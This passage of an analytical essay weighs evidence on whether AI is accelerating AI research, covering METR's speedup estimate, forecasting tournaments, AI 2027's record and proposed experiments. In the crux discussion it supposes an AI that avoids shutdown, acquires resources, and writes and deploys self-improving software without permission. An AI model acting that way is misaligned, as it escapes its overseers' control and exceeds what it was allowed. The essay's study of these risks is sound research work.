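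The essay also cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks that take people at least 16 hours, which was close to the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* tried to estimate beyond that limit by converting the model's gain on the capabilities index into a time horizon, and got 87 hours, more than two working weeks. METR's figure is a minimum, so they could both be correct, but the gap between them shows how little is known about the longest tasks that the best models can do.

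Anthropic acknowledges that public benchmarks can't measure how much AI speeds up AI development. OpenAI's data on its internal research tasks come closer. AI succeeded without human help on 86% of tasks under 15 minutes. That success rate is high enough to save researchers a lot of time, but not high enough for AI to do research independently. If nobody corrected any mistakes, a project that needed ten such tasks to succeed in a row would succeed only about 22% of the time. Agents can notice some of their own mistakes, so the real figure may be much higher, but someone still has to find the ones they miss.

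#### The shadow evaluations

Salvaggio describes the "shadow evaluations" of August 2026, which tested AI agents on whole research questions from unpublished papers. The agents persisted with failing approaches, and the researchers who wrote the papers rejected the agents' attempts.

The design has two advantages over an ordinary benchmark. The answers were not public, so the models could not have learned them in training, and the judges knew the questions better than anyone else. But the judges may also have been unusually strict, because a researcher who has spent months on a question has a strong opinion about how to answer it and could undervalue a different approach. The test would be more informative if the judges had also graded other people's attempts without knowing who wrote them.

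#### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI published a similar test in November 2026, using tasks from its own research. Its staff graded six recent models by hand against the standard they expect of their colleagues. No model met that standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%.

Those two models have roughly equal scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index, yet they differ by 17 points in real work. This is a good reason not to take METR's 1.9 too literally. If the index can fail to reflect such a difference between two companies' models, it can also fail to reflect one between a company's old and new models.

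The mistakes were similar to those in the shadow evaluations. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempt and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a serious weakness if AI is to decide which of its results to build on. They did better at some narrower tasks, and two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

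These failures are consistent with METR's estimate, because an assistant can double a researcher's speed without being able to do the job alone. METR agrees that people still make the most important contributions. But the failures are evidence against the stronger claim that AI is already close to directing research itself. They may also limit how much faster research can get, because people will have to keep supplying the judgement that the models lack.

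### Has progress accelerated anywhere else?

AI progress had already sped up before Anthropic's recent gains. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of AI capabilities. It fitted several curves to part of the data and checked which best predicted the rest. Three of the four showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

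Progress can accelerate because of a new method rather than because AI is doing the research. The first reasoning models came out in late 2024, well inside the period METR used as its baseline, so they don't easily explain a further speedup after October 2025. Another new method might explain it, but outsiders can't check because Anthropic has concealed the details of its recent algorithmic progress.

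Revenue is even harder to interpret. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of frontier companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a yearly rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined growth rate would rise as Anthropic became a larger part of the total, even if neither company sped up.

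*Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, an August 2026 METR note by Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush, instead examines public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models have raised the rate. A company can't improve such a record just by training its model for a benchmark. But the number of discoveries also depends on how many people are looking and how much they spend. If ten times as many people use AI to search for software flaws, they will probably find more even if AI doesn't make any of them better at searching.

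AI's record on algorithms matters much more to the self-improvement loop than its other records. A new theorem shows what AI can do, but it rarely makes the next model better. In April 2026, METR examined a more relevant case, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It sorted the improvements by whether people or AI agents had contributed them. Everyone can see each change in the contest and its effect. But a small model is cheap to train, so the contest leaves out the large, expensive experiments that might slow a company down.

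### Is the loop sustaining itself?

METR doesn't claim that the loop is self-sustaining. A roughly twofold speedup shows that Anthropic's research is moving faster, but the company has also been adding staff and chips, and a self-sustaining loop has to accelerate without those additions.

In the simple model, software can improve twice as fast in the long run only if research effort grows ninefold every year, assuming that effort used to triple every year and that r, the returns to effort, hasn't changed. METR likewise wrote that an acceleration would be surprising, because diminishing returns mean that it would probably take a remarkable increase in other inputs.

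Some of that increase may be impossible to repeat. For example, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. The share can't have been more than 1% at the start, so it can't grow a hundredfold again. If Anthropic made a similar change, part of its speedup could end when it has no more compute to move to coding models. The company could still run more agents by buying more chips, but that growth would come from an outside input.

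The increase could also come from better models, the only source that would make the loop self-sustaining. According to The Indian Express, METR found that AI's contribution to the acceleration had grown over time. You would expect that if each new model helped researchers more than the last, but also if the models had stayed equally useful and staff had learned to use more of them.

These possibilities imply very different amounts of progress. Suppose Anthropic's pace is now twice the old one. If the speedup stays at 2, the next three years will bring six years of progress at the old pace. If it fades to 1.5, then 1.2, then 1, they will bring 3.7 years. If it doubles every year, to 4, 8 and 16, they will bring 28. A single estimate from October 2026 fits all three paths. METR mentions evidence that some growth rates have risen further in recent months. That would favour the fastest path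 if it continued, but a few months of data from a handful of unreleased models can't show that it will.

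## Whose forecasts have held up so far?

Nobody can tell yet which of those paths AI research is on, but some older forecasts can now be checked. Skeptics underestimated how quickly AI would improve on benchmarks. The record of forecasts about self-improvement itself is much shorter, and both sides have made mistakes.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were experts in one of these fields, and others were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests. Most of the skeptics in a later project, which paired people worried about AI with people who weren't, were superforecasters, so the superforecasters' tournament results are a rough guide to how skeptics have done.

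By September 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened on four AI benchmarks:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
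| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off. The experts gave each of the four results 2.2 to 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. All four results reflect the same surprise, that language models improved faster than expected. Counted as one surprise, they favour the experts' view of AI by about 3 to 1. If they were independent, they would favour it by about 65 to 1.

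The experts may also have done better partly because they were more optimistic about technology. They were more optimistic than the superforecasters about clean energy too, where their optimism made them less accurate. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

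None of the four benchmark questions was about whether AI would speed up AI research. Companies could have achieved all these results with larger training runs and methods that people invented. Someone who gave Olympiad gold a 2% chance was badly wrong about AI's abilities, but could still be right that each improvement will be harder to find than the last.

### Forecasting a threefold acceleration

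METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked about self-improvement more directly in a small pilot study in 2025. They surveyed ten superforecasters and eight experts with experience in AI research or AI forecasting. METR describes the study in *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025).

They estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast. The study measured progress in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. If a new model uses twice as much compute as an old one, and its algorithms need half as much for the same performance, its effective compute is four times as high. A threefold acceleration meant that at some point before 2029, effective compute would grow as much in two years as in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

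| | Experts (median) | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a threefold acceleration | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI outperforms people at month-long, open-ended research projects | 20.5% | 18% |

Under the condition in the second row, the superforecasters more than doubled their estimate, which removed most of their disagreement with the experts. Both groups still thought a threefold acceleration by 2029 was unlikely. The experts thought it more likely than not only if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, and some superforecasters doubted it even in that case.

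The two groups disagreed much more about the consequences. Both estimated the probability of four extreme events, including a halving or doubling of the world's energy use in a single year. The superforecasters' median estimate was below 0.5% for each event, while the experts' was above 18%. Telling both groups to assume a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration did not close the gap. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that artificial general intelligence had arrived and would transform the world. The superforecasters were split on whether it implied general intelligence, and they expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the worst effects.

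Eighteen people are too few to represent either group, and some of them seem to have understood the questions differently. The survey is still useful because it separates skeptics who doubt that research will speed up from those who accept the speedup but doubt that it will change the world very much.

The threefold acceleration may also be closer than either group expected. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that growth in the best score on its capabilities index became 90% faster in April 2024. METR measured a 1.9-fold speedup at Anthropic against a baseline that begins in March 2024, so this speedup is in addition to the one Epoch found. Multiplying the two gives about 3.6 times the pace of 2022–2024. Using METR's lower figure of 1.4, which compares Anthropic with all developers, gives about 2.7 times.

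This calculation is very rough. It combines one company's scores with those of the whole industry, leaves out 2018 to 2022, and assumes that the faster pace will last for two years. The question also doesn't isolate the effect of self-improvement. The acceleration in 2024 coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, so AI progress could triple in speed even if self-improvement caused only part of the change. The experts would then have been right to give a tripling a higher probability, but not necessarily because they understood self-improvement better.

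### Is reality keeping up with *AI 2027*?

AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* makes the most detailed public predictions about self-improvement, and the group has graded it twice. In February 2026, its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* put progress on the measurable predictions at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario predicted that AI would score 85% on the coding test SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

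The 65% depends on how you combine the predictions. Seven of the 15 were about compute, so the authors averaged within each category before averaging the categories. A simple average of all 15 gives 75%. They also found an error in a graph of time horizons they had published with the scenario. Time horizons were growing at 66% of the pace shown in that graph, but slightly faster than the pace in a corrected version.

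By August, the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) had raised the overall figure to 70–90%. The two grades aren't fully comparable, because the authors removed some old predictions, including forecasts of mid-2025 benchmark scores that had been too high. They also admitted several misses. China had apparently not merged its AI projects into a national effort, Anthropic and OpenAI had weaker security than the scenario's leading company, and a survey showed no rise in how much the public cares about AI.

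*AI 2027 tracker*, an outside assessment from April 2026, counted 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track. Only four were behind schedule, but the other 22 were still emerging or impossible to test.

Skeptics such as Naam can therefore point out that progress has been slower than in *AI 2027*, by its authors' own measure. But the delay is short compared with the gap between the scenario and a takeoff lasting decades. In the scenario, AI goes from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. If growth in chips and staff also slows, as the authors expect, it would happen between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

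Proponents can't just move the scenario's dates later either, because the predictions that have come due describe the period before recursive self-improvement is supposed to take off. If the scenario is right about revenue and coding agents in 2025, its authors understood the AI industry well, but they could still be wrong about how quickly automated researchers would improve their successors.

#### The prediction about research speed

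The most important prediction here is that AI would make AI software progress 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. In early 2026, the speedup seemed well behind schedule. AI Futures Project (2026) told a reader that its estimate for late 2025 was about what it had originally assumed for early 2025, before METR's trial found that AI slowed programmers down.

METR's November report changed that impression. In the newsletter thezvi, Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic's doubled pace is several months ahead of the scenario. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, also thinks the world may be a few months ahead, because she dates the equivalent speedup in the scenario to early 2027. But the scenario's authors date it to the end of 2026, which makes the lead smaller.

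METR's 1.9 is also broader than the scenario's, because it covers all progress in Anthropic's models, whatever the cause, while the scenario's covers only AI's effect on software. Counting only the part that METR guesses is due to AI lowers its figure to about 1.6. If software accounts for 60–80% of all progress, that implies AI made software progress 1.8 to 2 times as fast, which would put *AI 2027* almost exactly on schedule.

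The match could easily be a coincidence, because METR's range for the overall speedup implies a software speedup anywhere from about 1.3 to 2.9. On this measure, the scenario seemed about a year behind schedule in February and on schedule in November. The change probably reflects better measurement as well as better AI.

### Forecasters who expected less

Some people who take self-improvement very seriously also expected a smaller speedup. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, expected AI to make progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026. METR's team did not expect a substantial acceleration either. Greenblatt now says he was seriously wrong, Rodriguez reports, and that METR's findings make superintelligence within one to two years seem much more likely to him.

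How wrong Greenblatt was depends on how you read the evidence. If AI made progress 1.6 times as fast, the speedup from AI was two to four times as large as he expected. But Rodriguez also describes an objection from Toby Ord, who points out that Anthropic's Mythos came from a much bigger training run, which usually produces a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump, Ord finds that scores are rising only about 1.4 times as fast as before. If AI caused 80% of that smaller speedup, it made progress about 1.3 times as fast, which is at the top of Greenblatt's range.

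Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, replies that METR based its conclusion mainly on evidence that Anthropic redacted, not on the scores. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, checked the speedup against public data expecting to cast doubt on it, but came away convinced. These are reasons to think Greenblatt's forecast was too low, although the evidence that could settle the matter is still secret.

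His mistake doesn't support the charge that skeptics ignore self-improvement. In *AIs will greatly change research engineering within AI*, he predicted that automated research would probably speed up AI progress massively, but only once AI was more capable. He gave a 15% chance that AI limited to eight-hour tasks would more than double the pace of progress. Anthropic's models can now complete longer tasks, so the recent doubling doesn't prove that forecast wrong.

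Greenblatt had already corrected himself once in 2026. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he wrote that AI could handle software tasks about 20 times as long as those in METR's tests if the results were easy to check. He had expected about four times as long. He also raised his forecast for progress that year, because more useful AI speeds up AI research.

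Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, published forecasts on 14 January 2026. A month later, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that her forecasts for software engineering already seemed much too conservative.

### Forecasts that came too early

Proponents have also expected too much. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by the end of the twentieth century, and Yudkowsky set a target date of 2010 for a seed AI. Neither was built by those dates.

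Leopold Aschenbrenner's essays have done better so far. *Situational Awareness, a two year scorecard* (2026) judged three of his eight major predictions to be on track and one, that open-source models would fade, to be clearly wrong. The other four were still open or too early to grade. His deadline for artificial general intelligence is the end of 2027.

Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 has less time left. Greenblatt gave it about a 6% chance in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. He may have underestimated the speed of research and still be right to doubt Anthropic's date.

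*AI 2027* predicted an earlier arrival of superhuman coders than FutureSearch, a company that studied its models before publication. FutureSearch expected research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention to slow progress. It writes that *AI 2027*'s forecasters moved towards its later dates during 2025, and that two of them moved back towards earlier dates in early 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding went from late 2029 to mid-2028.

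It is sensible to change a forecast in response to evidence, but if a few months of data can move the date by more than a year, the evidence doesn't constrain it well. Eli Lifland, another author, allowed for this uncertainty in his original forecast. The authors' model predicted a superhuman coder by December 2028, but he chose 2030 because he suspected the model contained mistakes he couldn't identify. He now thinks the later date looks more accurate.

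Future forecasts from the AI Futures Project will be harder to score because the project now predicts what will happen if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, without a deliberate slowdown. This makes sense for studying the technology, but if the dates pass without a takeoff, people could argue about whether the forecast was wrong or the condition wasn't met.

### Can a good record so far support a view on takeoff?

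The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between short-term accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks in the tournament were all close to zero. If accurate forecasters had tended to share one view of the long-term danger, that would have been a reason to trust that view.

A method that forecasts well in the short term can still be very bad at predicting a takeoff. In the tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. That algorithm would keep doing well until the year a takeoff began, and then it would fail. Someone who correctly expected a takeoff in 2030 might have looked less accurate than the algorithm for most of the 2020s.

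Even a perfect forecast of the next few years might not help settle the dispute. In the simple model of recursive self-improvement, the first doubling of software efficiency can take the same time whether later doublings come faster or slower. Two forecasters who disagree completely about r, the returns to research effort, could therefore both predict the timing of that first doubling exactly.

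## What evidence would change each side's mind?

If two people agree about the next doubling but disagree about what happens after it, they need some other observation to settle their dispute. Forecasters use the word "crux" for a question whose answer would change someone's view of a larger dispute. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who disagreed about AI risk to look for cruxes. After two months, the best shared crux they had found would close only about a twentieth of the gap between their views.

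### Eight weeks of argument

The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would change each side's mind. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the method and results. The journal Risk Analysis published a later version in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*.

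Eleven of the participants were skeptics, nine of them superforecasters. In the institute's 2022 tournament, all eleven had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. The other eleven, who were worried about AI, were AI safety researchers and other people who knew the subject well. The search for them began with recommendations from Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants read background material, argued on a private forum and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 hours for the median concerned participant.

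The skeptics and the concerned group estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The skeptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Even this small change was partly due to outside events. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates gave the public and political response to AI as the reason.

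Misunderstanding doesn't explain the result very well, because by the end each side could list the other's best arguments much as the other side did.

### How much is a crux worth?

The participants and organisers thought of about 250 possible cruxes. They spent ten minutes forecasting each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four.

A good crux has to matter to the person, and it has to have a reasonable chance of going either way. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% and thinks a certain event has a 20% chance of happening by 2030. If it happens, this person's estimate will fall to 6.2%. If it doesn't, the estimate will rise to 29.7%. The two possible estimates, weighted by their chances, must average out to the present one, and they do:

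0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 1.24% + 23.76% = 25%

If the average came to 28%, the person would already have a reason to say 28% today.

The score depends on how far each answer would move the estimate. On the logarithmic scale that the project used, a move from q to p has the size:

D = p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The fall to 6.2% has a size of 0.123 and the rise to 29.7% a size of 0.0057. Their average, weighted by 20% and 80%, is about 0.029. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would score the maximum, 0.562, so this crux provides about 5% of the information the person lacks. That was typical of the project, where the median concerned participant's own best crux scored 5.3% of the maximum and the median skeptic's scored 9.5%.

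A skeptic who expects to stay skeptical may just be consistent, because the averaging rule also limits how much they can expect to change their mind. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that they will later put it above 1%, because a 10% chance of believing 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%.

### The best shared crux

The crux that did most to bring the groups together was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The project's calculation for one fairly typical pair, under the pseudonyms Blake and Yael, shows how it would work:

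| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk estimate now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.2% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they don't | 0.2% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%, which the researchers combined into 22%. That makes the expected gap 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, a reduction of one point. Rosenberg and colleagues report 21.5, apparently because they applied a percentage from their logarithmic measure to the gap in points. Either way, roughly 95% of the disagreement would remain.

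If evaluators found these abilities, Blake and Yael would disagree more than before. They would agree more only if evaluators didn't find them, because Yael would then worry less.

### Evidence of self-improvement left skeptics calm

Two of the ten-minute questions were about self-improvement, and two were about abilities that people often mention in the same debate. The table gives each group's median answers. Before considering any of these events, the concerned group put the risk at 25% and the skeptics at 0.1%.

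| Event by 2030 | Chance (concerned / skeptics) | Risk if it happens (concerned / skeptics) |
|---|---|---|
| The compute needed for a top benchmark result falls 100-fold within a month | 15% / 2% | 32% / 0.30% |
| An AI, unasked, writes AI software that is better at writing AI software, and deploys it without permission | 10% / 2% | 30% / 0.21% |
| AI can reliably write more than 10,000 lines of code without a bug | 65% / 70% | 25% / 0.12% |
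| AI solves one of several famous open problems in mathematics | 10% / 20% | 20% / 0.12% |

The hundredfold fall in compute was the second-best shared crux, because both groups thought it very unlikely unless AI had learned to improve itself. But it would only triple the skeptics' estimate of the risk of extinction, to 0.3%. They also doubted later steps, such as that an AI would want to harm people and that it could kill everyone. Proof of recursive self-improvement might therefore settle the dispute about takeoff but leave most of the dispute about extinction unresolved.

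The hundredfold threshold is also very high. If software efficiency normally triples every year, a decade of progress in one year would mean a gain of about 2.5-fold a month. The answer to the question could therefore be "no" even if the acceleration that many proponents fear had happened.

The researchers in Field's interviews mentioned coding more often than any other milestone. It was useless as a shared crux here because both groups expected it, and the skeptics' estimate would be the same whether or not it happened. The mathematics question was whether AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of Hilbert's unsolved problems or one of the unsolved Millennium Prize problems. Skeptics thought such a result more likely than the concerned group did, but it would not have changed either group's mind very much.

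#### Demonstrations and long arguments

The concerned participants were willing to rely on multi-step theoretical arguments. The skeptics thought such arguments usually fail in a complicated world, and they wanted to see dangerous abilities demonstrated. This difference affected whom they trusted. Of the questions with a 2030 deadline, the most informative for the concerned group was whether three of five named AI safety researchers would halve their own estimates of the risk. The median skeptic would not have changed their view at all in response to that, and would have learned most from superforecasters changing their minds.

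Skeptics and concerned participants largely agreed that powerful AI was coming. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the skeptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045. Skeptics expected a long tail of tasks that still needed people, slow progress in robotics, a shortage of training data, and perhaps a decision not to deploy powerful AI widely. Several concerned participants expected human-level AI to speed up further AI research, so that displacement would come much sooner.

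The 405 years may exaggerate the disagreement about AI's abilities. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether AI would count as having displaced humans if people deferred to AI advisers that served them faithfully, or slowly turned themselves into artificial minds. Two people who expect equally capable AI could give very different dates if they answer that question differently.

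The estimates are also unstable. One question asked about two disasters caused by AI, the second larger than the first. The concerned group's median risk if this happened was 37% in ten-minute forecasts, but 17% when they spent an hour on the question. With more time, they treated the event as a reason to worry less rather than more. Nobody spent an hour on the two self-improvement questions.

### Five observations that would separate the two sides

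A better test of the dispute would measure something about the self-improvement loop itself that the two sides expect to turn out differently. Many forecasts describe outcomes that both sides could expect. In Interconnects, for example, Lambert predicts that within a few years AI will be 95% reliable at many things that used to work 1–5% of the time, while software development stays under largely the same constraints. Someone who expects a takeoff could predict the same gains in reliability just before it.

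These five observations would be more informative:

| Observation | A skeptic would predict | A proponent would predict | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress per unit of compute | Software improves at about the old rate, or more slowly, although AI does more of the research | Software improves faster and faster, without matching growth in staff or chips | Train models with the methods of different years on the same compute and data |
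| Research completed without people | AI finishes well-specified projects, but people still choose the questions and spot dead ends | AI completes longer and vaguer projects until it handles the whole process | Give people and AI the same unpublished questions, and hide from the judges who did the work |
| Output when experiment compute is fixed | Adding agents soon stops helping | Adding agents keeps helping, because they design cheaper and better experiments | Run 10 and then 100 times as many agents on the same experiment budget |
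| Change in the speedup between model generations | The speedup levels off or shrinks | Each new model increases the speedup | Repeat one measurement for every model, and subtract the effect of new staff and chips |
| A plateau despite automation | Progress stops accelerating even though AI does nearly all the work | Progress keeps accelerating as AI takes over the last tasks | Compare the pace of progress with AI's share of the work over several generations |

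Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that whether automated research would speed up AI progress depends enormously on software progress, which very few people understand well. The first test would measure software progress directly. It must keep the training data the same, because otherwise a newer model may be better only because it learned from better examples.

AI doing research without human help would seriously undermine Lambert's view that people will have to keep supplying the judgement. It would be less likely to persuade Naam, who already expects AI to work autonomously one day and could still predict that the gains will shrink.

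The test with a fixed experiment budget needs a large number of agents. With ten times the labour, elasticities of substitution of 0.5 and 1 imply speedups of 1.8 and 3.2, which a noisy experiment might not distinguish. With a hundred times the labour, the speedups are 2 and 10, which would be easy to tell apart. Agents make this test possible, since no company could hire a hundred times as many people for a month.

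Evidence that the speedup grows from one model to the next would bear most directly on the dispute, but such growth is hard to detect. METR's main estimate of the speedup at Anthropic was 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If the estimate rose to 2.4 with the next model, the increase could easily be measurement error.

A long plateau would be the strongest evidence against the proponents. If AI did nearly all the research at a leading company for two or three model generations and progress didn't accelerate, it would be hard to keep predicting an explosion from automation alone. Proponents could still blame a temporary chip shortage, a benchmark that had reached its maximum score or a deliberate slowdown, so the two sides would need to agree beforehand on how long a plateau has to last and which explanations count.

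#### How many results would it take?

One result would rarely be enough. Suppose a skeptic gives a self-accelerating loop a 10% chance and a proponent gives it 60%. Both agree that the speedup has an 80% chance of growing with each new model if the loop is accelerating and a 30% chance if it isn't. Bayes' rule then gives these estimates:

| Result | Skeptic | Proponent |
|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 10% | 60% |
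| The speedup grows once | 23% | 80% |
| It grows three times in a row | 68% | 97% |
| It fails to grow once | 3% | 30% |
| It fails to grow twice in a row | 1% | 11% |

After one positive result, the skeptic and the proponent disagree more than before, although both have reacted correctly. After three positive results, the skeptic thinks an accelerating loop is more likely than not. Two negative results would lower the proponent's estimate to about where the skeptic's started. Real tests would be less informative than the ones in this example, because one flaw in the method could distort all of them in the same direction.

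### Experiments that researchers have proposed

Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that researchers have already learned most of what they can from existing data. Their estimates of r, the returns to research effort, fall on both sides of 1. One problem is that measures of research effort miss ideas that come from outside the group being counted. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses a technique inspired by work on computer vision, so a count of language researchers leaves out some of the people who contributed. Counting one company's staff and chips likewise misses what it learned from universities.

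The choice of model matters just as much. Ho and Whitfill estimate OpenAI's logarithmic growth rates at 1.3 for compute, 0.85 for staff and 1.1 for software efficiency, and give compute a weight of about two thirds in research. Those figures imply that r is 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85), or about 0.96, which is a borderline case. But if AI multiplies only the labour and the supply of chips stays fixed, r must be multiplied by labour's weight of one third. That leaves about 0.32, and the loop fades quickly.

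One proposed test of the assumption that compute has a weight of two thirds is to give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much each group improves the software. If the assumption is right, researchers with a tenth of the compute should achieve about a fifth as much. If they achieve half as much, the weight is only about 0.3, and 70% of r would survive a fixed supply of chips. Random allocation matters because companies normally give the most chips to the people and projects they already think are best.

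Another experiment would test whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. If they usually do, automated researchers could make a lot of progress with small experiments. If the gains often disappear in large runs, compute is a much more serious bottleneck.

Ho and Whitfill also want to know how much software progress comes from better data. A company could test this by training four models, one for each pairing of an old or new algorithm with an old or new dataset. If most of the improvement came from the new dataset, Ho and Whitfill would think a software intelligence explosion less likely.

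None of these experiments would cover the conditions of an actual explosion, in which research labour might grow by several orders of magnitude within a few years. The model they use comes from the study of whole economies, where research effort grows by a few percent a year. Even with a good measurement of r, the model would still imply that infinitely many brilliant researchers could make infinite progress in five minutes, because it puts no limit on how much work can happen in parallel.

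A commenter doubted that the experiments would add much to existing machine learning research, and proposed studying the obstacles to automating real research tasks, such as AI's need for large amounts of data and its difficulty learning on the job. Such studies would help predict when AI can take over research, but wouldn't show whether progress accelerates afterwards, which is what Ho and Whitfill want to find out.

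### What outsiders can't see

Secrecy makes the most useful tests the hardest to check. Outsiders can give a public model an unpublished research question, or compare published training methods on small models. They can't test methods at full size, because that takes as much compute as a frontier training run. They also can't measure the speedup inside a company without its internal scores and its records of staff and compute. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

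The dispute can continue even if everyone is reasonable, when people have seen different evidence and cannot show it to each other. An employee who has seen three generations of internal models may reasonably expect an acceleration, while a professor who has seen only the public ones may reasonably doubt it.

Chan and colleagues recommend that companies and independent organisations track measures such as how researchers spend their time and what share of research spending goes on capital rather than people. Sharing these measures would reveal less about a company's methods than sharing its training recipes would. The measures would need careful interpretation, since spending might shift from salaries to chips because AI was replacing researchers or just because chips had become more expensive.

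A company could go further by registering a test with an outside evaluator before training its next model and letting the evaluator publish only the change in the speedup. Competitors would learn little about how the company achieved it. Readers would still have to trust the evaluator, but the company couldn't choose the measure after seeing the result.

### Could the evidence come too late?

The clearest evidence of an intelligence explosion would be the explosion itself, so skeptics who want a demonstration are asking for evidence that tends to come last. They can answer that warnings based on theory have been far too early before, as when Yudkowsky hoped to have a seed AI by 2010.

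In the earlier example with r = 2, software efficiency first doubles after 12 months and would become infinite at about 41 months. The first sign of acceleration is that the second doubling is faster than the first, and by the time anyone can observe this, half of the 41 months have passed. An observer who waits for a third doubling to be sure has about 14 months left, and one who waits for a fourth has about 10. The month of hundredfold growth that both groups in the adversarial collaboration would have found alarming would end about three days before efficiency became infinite.

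The METR crux would bring the two sides together mainly if evaluators didn't find the dangerous abilities, and nobody can be sure of that until the deadline at the end of 2030. *AI 2027* forecasts fully automated coding years before then.

Some measures that researchers have proposed for companies have the same weakness. Chan and colleagues suggest examining past defects in AI development for how serious they were, how much human and machine review they had received, and how long they went unnoticed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes these as lagging indicators, which Chan and colleagues acknowledge. If research runs at twice its old pace and staff take six months to find a serious defect, the company's models will by then have advanced as much as they used to in a year.

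A measurement also needs a threshold for action. Anthropic has published figures on its staff's productivity, AI's role in its development work, and its ability to oversee its agents and intervene. According to *Comprehension Audits*, the company has not proposed a value of these measures at which it would limit the automation of its research.

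## What depends on the answer for AI risk and policy?

Where to set such a threshold depends on what it is supposed to prevent. Only some of the dangers people fear from AI require a fast takeoff, so even someone who is certain there will be no intelligence explosion has reasons to worry.

### Which dangers need a fast takeoff?

The argument that depends most on the speed of takeoff is that people will have too little time to correct mistakes. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made it in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026). He writes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, in a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Developers would have to spend that time on alignment, which means making AI pursue the goals they intend. They will have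 the time anyway if takeoff lasts decades.

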